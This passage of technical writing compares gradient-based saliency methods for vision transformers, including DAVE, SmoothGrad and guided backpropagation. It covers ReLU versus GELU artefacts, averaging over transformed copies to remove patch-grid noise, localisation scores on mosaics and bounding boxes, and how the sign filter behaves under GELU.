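The method drops the second part and keeps only the operator. This would change nothing in a network of convolutions and ReLUs, because a ReLU's operator is its forward gate, which is constant except at the kink, so the second part is zero. The instability that *DAVE* removes must therefore come from something other than ReLU gating.

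Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained one vision transformer with ReLUs and one with GELUs on Imagenette. The plain gradient's expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLUs and 0.248 with GELUs, whereas their theory predicts a higher frequency with ReLUs. So ReLU gates are not necessary for artefacts, though they may still cause much of the speckle in convolutional networks, where smoother activations did help.

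To remove the grid, *DAVE* computes 50 maps of the image after small rotations, shifts, flips and added noise, moves each map back to the original position, and averages them. Shifting the image moves it relative to the patches, so the grid averages out while marks that move with the image remain. A low-pass filter like FORGrad's would blur those marks along with the grid. Finally, *DAVE* multiplies the average by the image.

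On mosaics of four photographs, a uniform map would place 25% of its total on the correct one. For the standard ViT-B/16 transformer, the gradient times the input placed 33% there, SmoothGrad 34% and *DAVE* 60%. SmoothGrad's small gain is consistent with most of the artefacts being the same in every noisy copy. In a test with bounding boxes, *DAVE* placed 78.6% of its total inside the box, slightly less than the 80.8% for a coarser variant of LRP made for transformers.

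Dropping the second part of the derivative can also make a *DAVE* map leave out a patch that the output depends on. Suppose the output is a(x₁) · x₂, where patch 1 only determines how much attention patch 2 receives. Changing patch 1 changes the output, but the operator attributes nothing to patch 1. A guided map can have the same problem when the sign filter removes a real influence.

### Guided backpropagation in a transformer

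*Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), which applies guided backpropagation to networks that answer questions about images, defines it as ordinary backpropagation with a different rule at ReLUs. Under that definition, guided backpropagation gives the plain gradient when a network has no ReLUs. This probably explains why the two methods have identical values for the SoftPlus network and the vision transformer in the table above, since software that changes only the ReLUs would return the plain gradient for these networks.

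The sign filter could be extended to GELU in more than one way, because GELU's derivative is negative when z is below about −0.75. At z = −1 the derivative is −0.083, so an arriving signal of 2 leaves as −0.17 and an arriving signal of −2 leaves as 0.17. A filter on arriving signals would keep only the −0.17, while a filter on departing signals would keep only the 0.17. With a ReLU the two filters always give the same result, because its gate never changes a signal's sign.

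Guided backpropagation can produce a map for a transformer trained with ReLUs, but it filters negative signals only inside the layers that process each token separately. Negative signals still pass freely through attention. In the Imagenette experiment, guided backpropagation raised the expected frequency of the ReLU transformer's maps from 0.239 to 0.253, so it didn't make them smoother. Interpreting guided maps of vision transformers, such as those in the 2026 study of brain scans in Parkinson's disease, requires knowing which activation function the network uses and how the software handles it.
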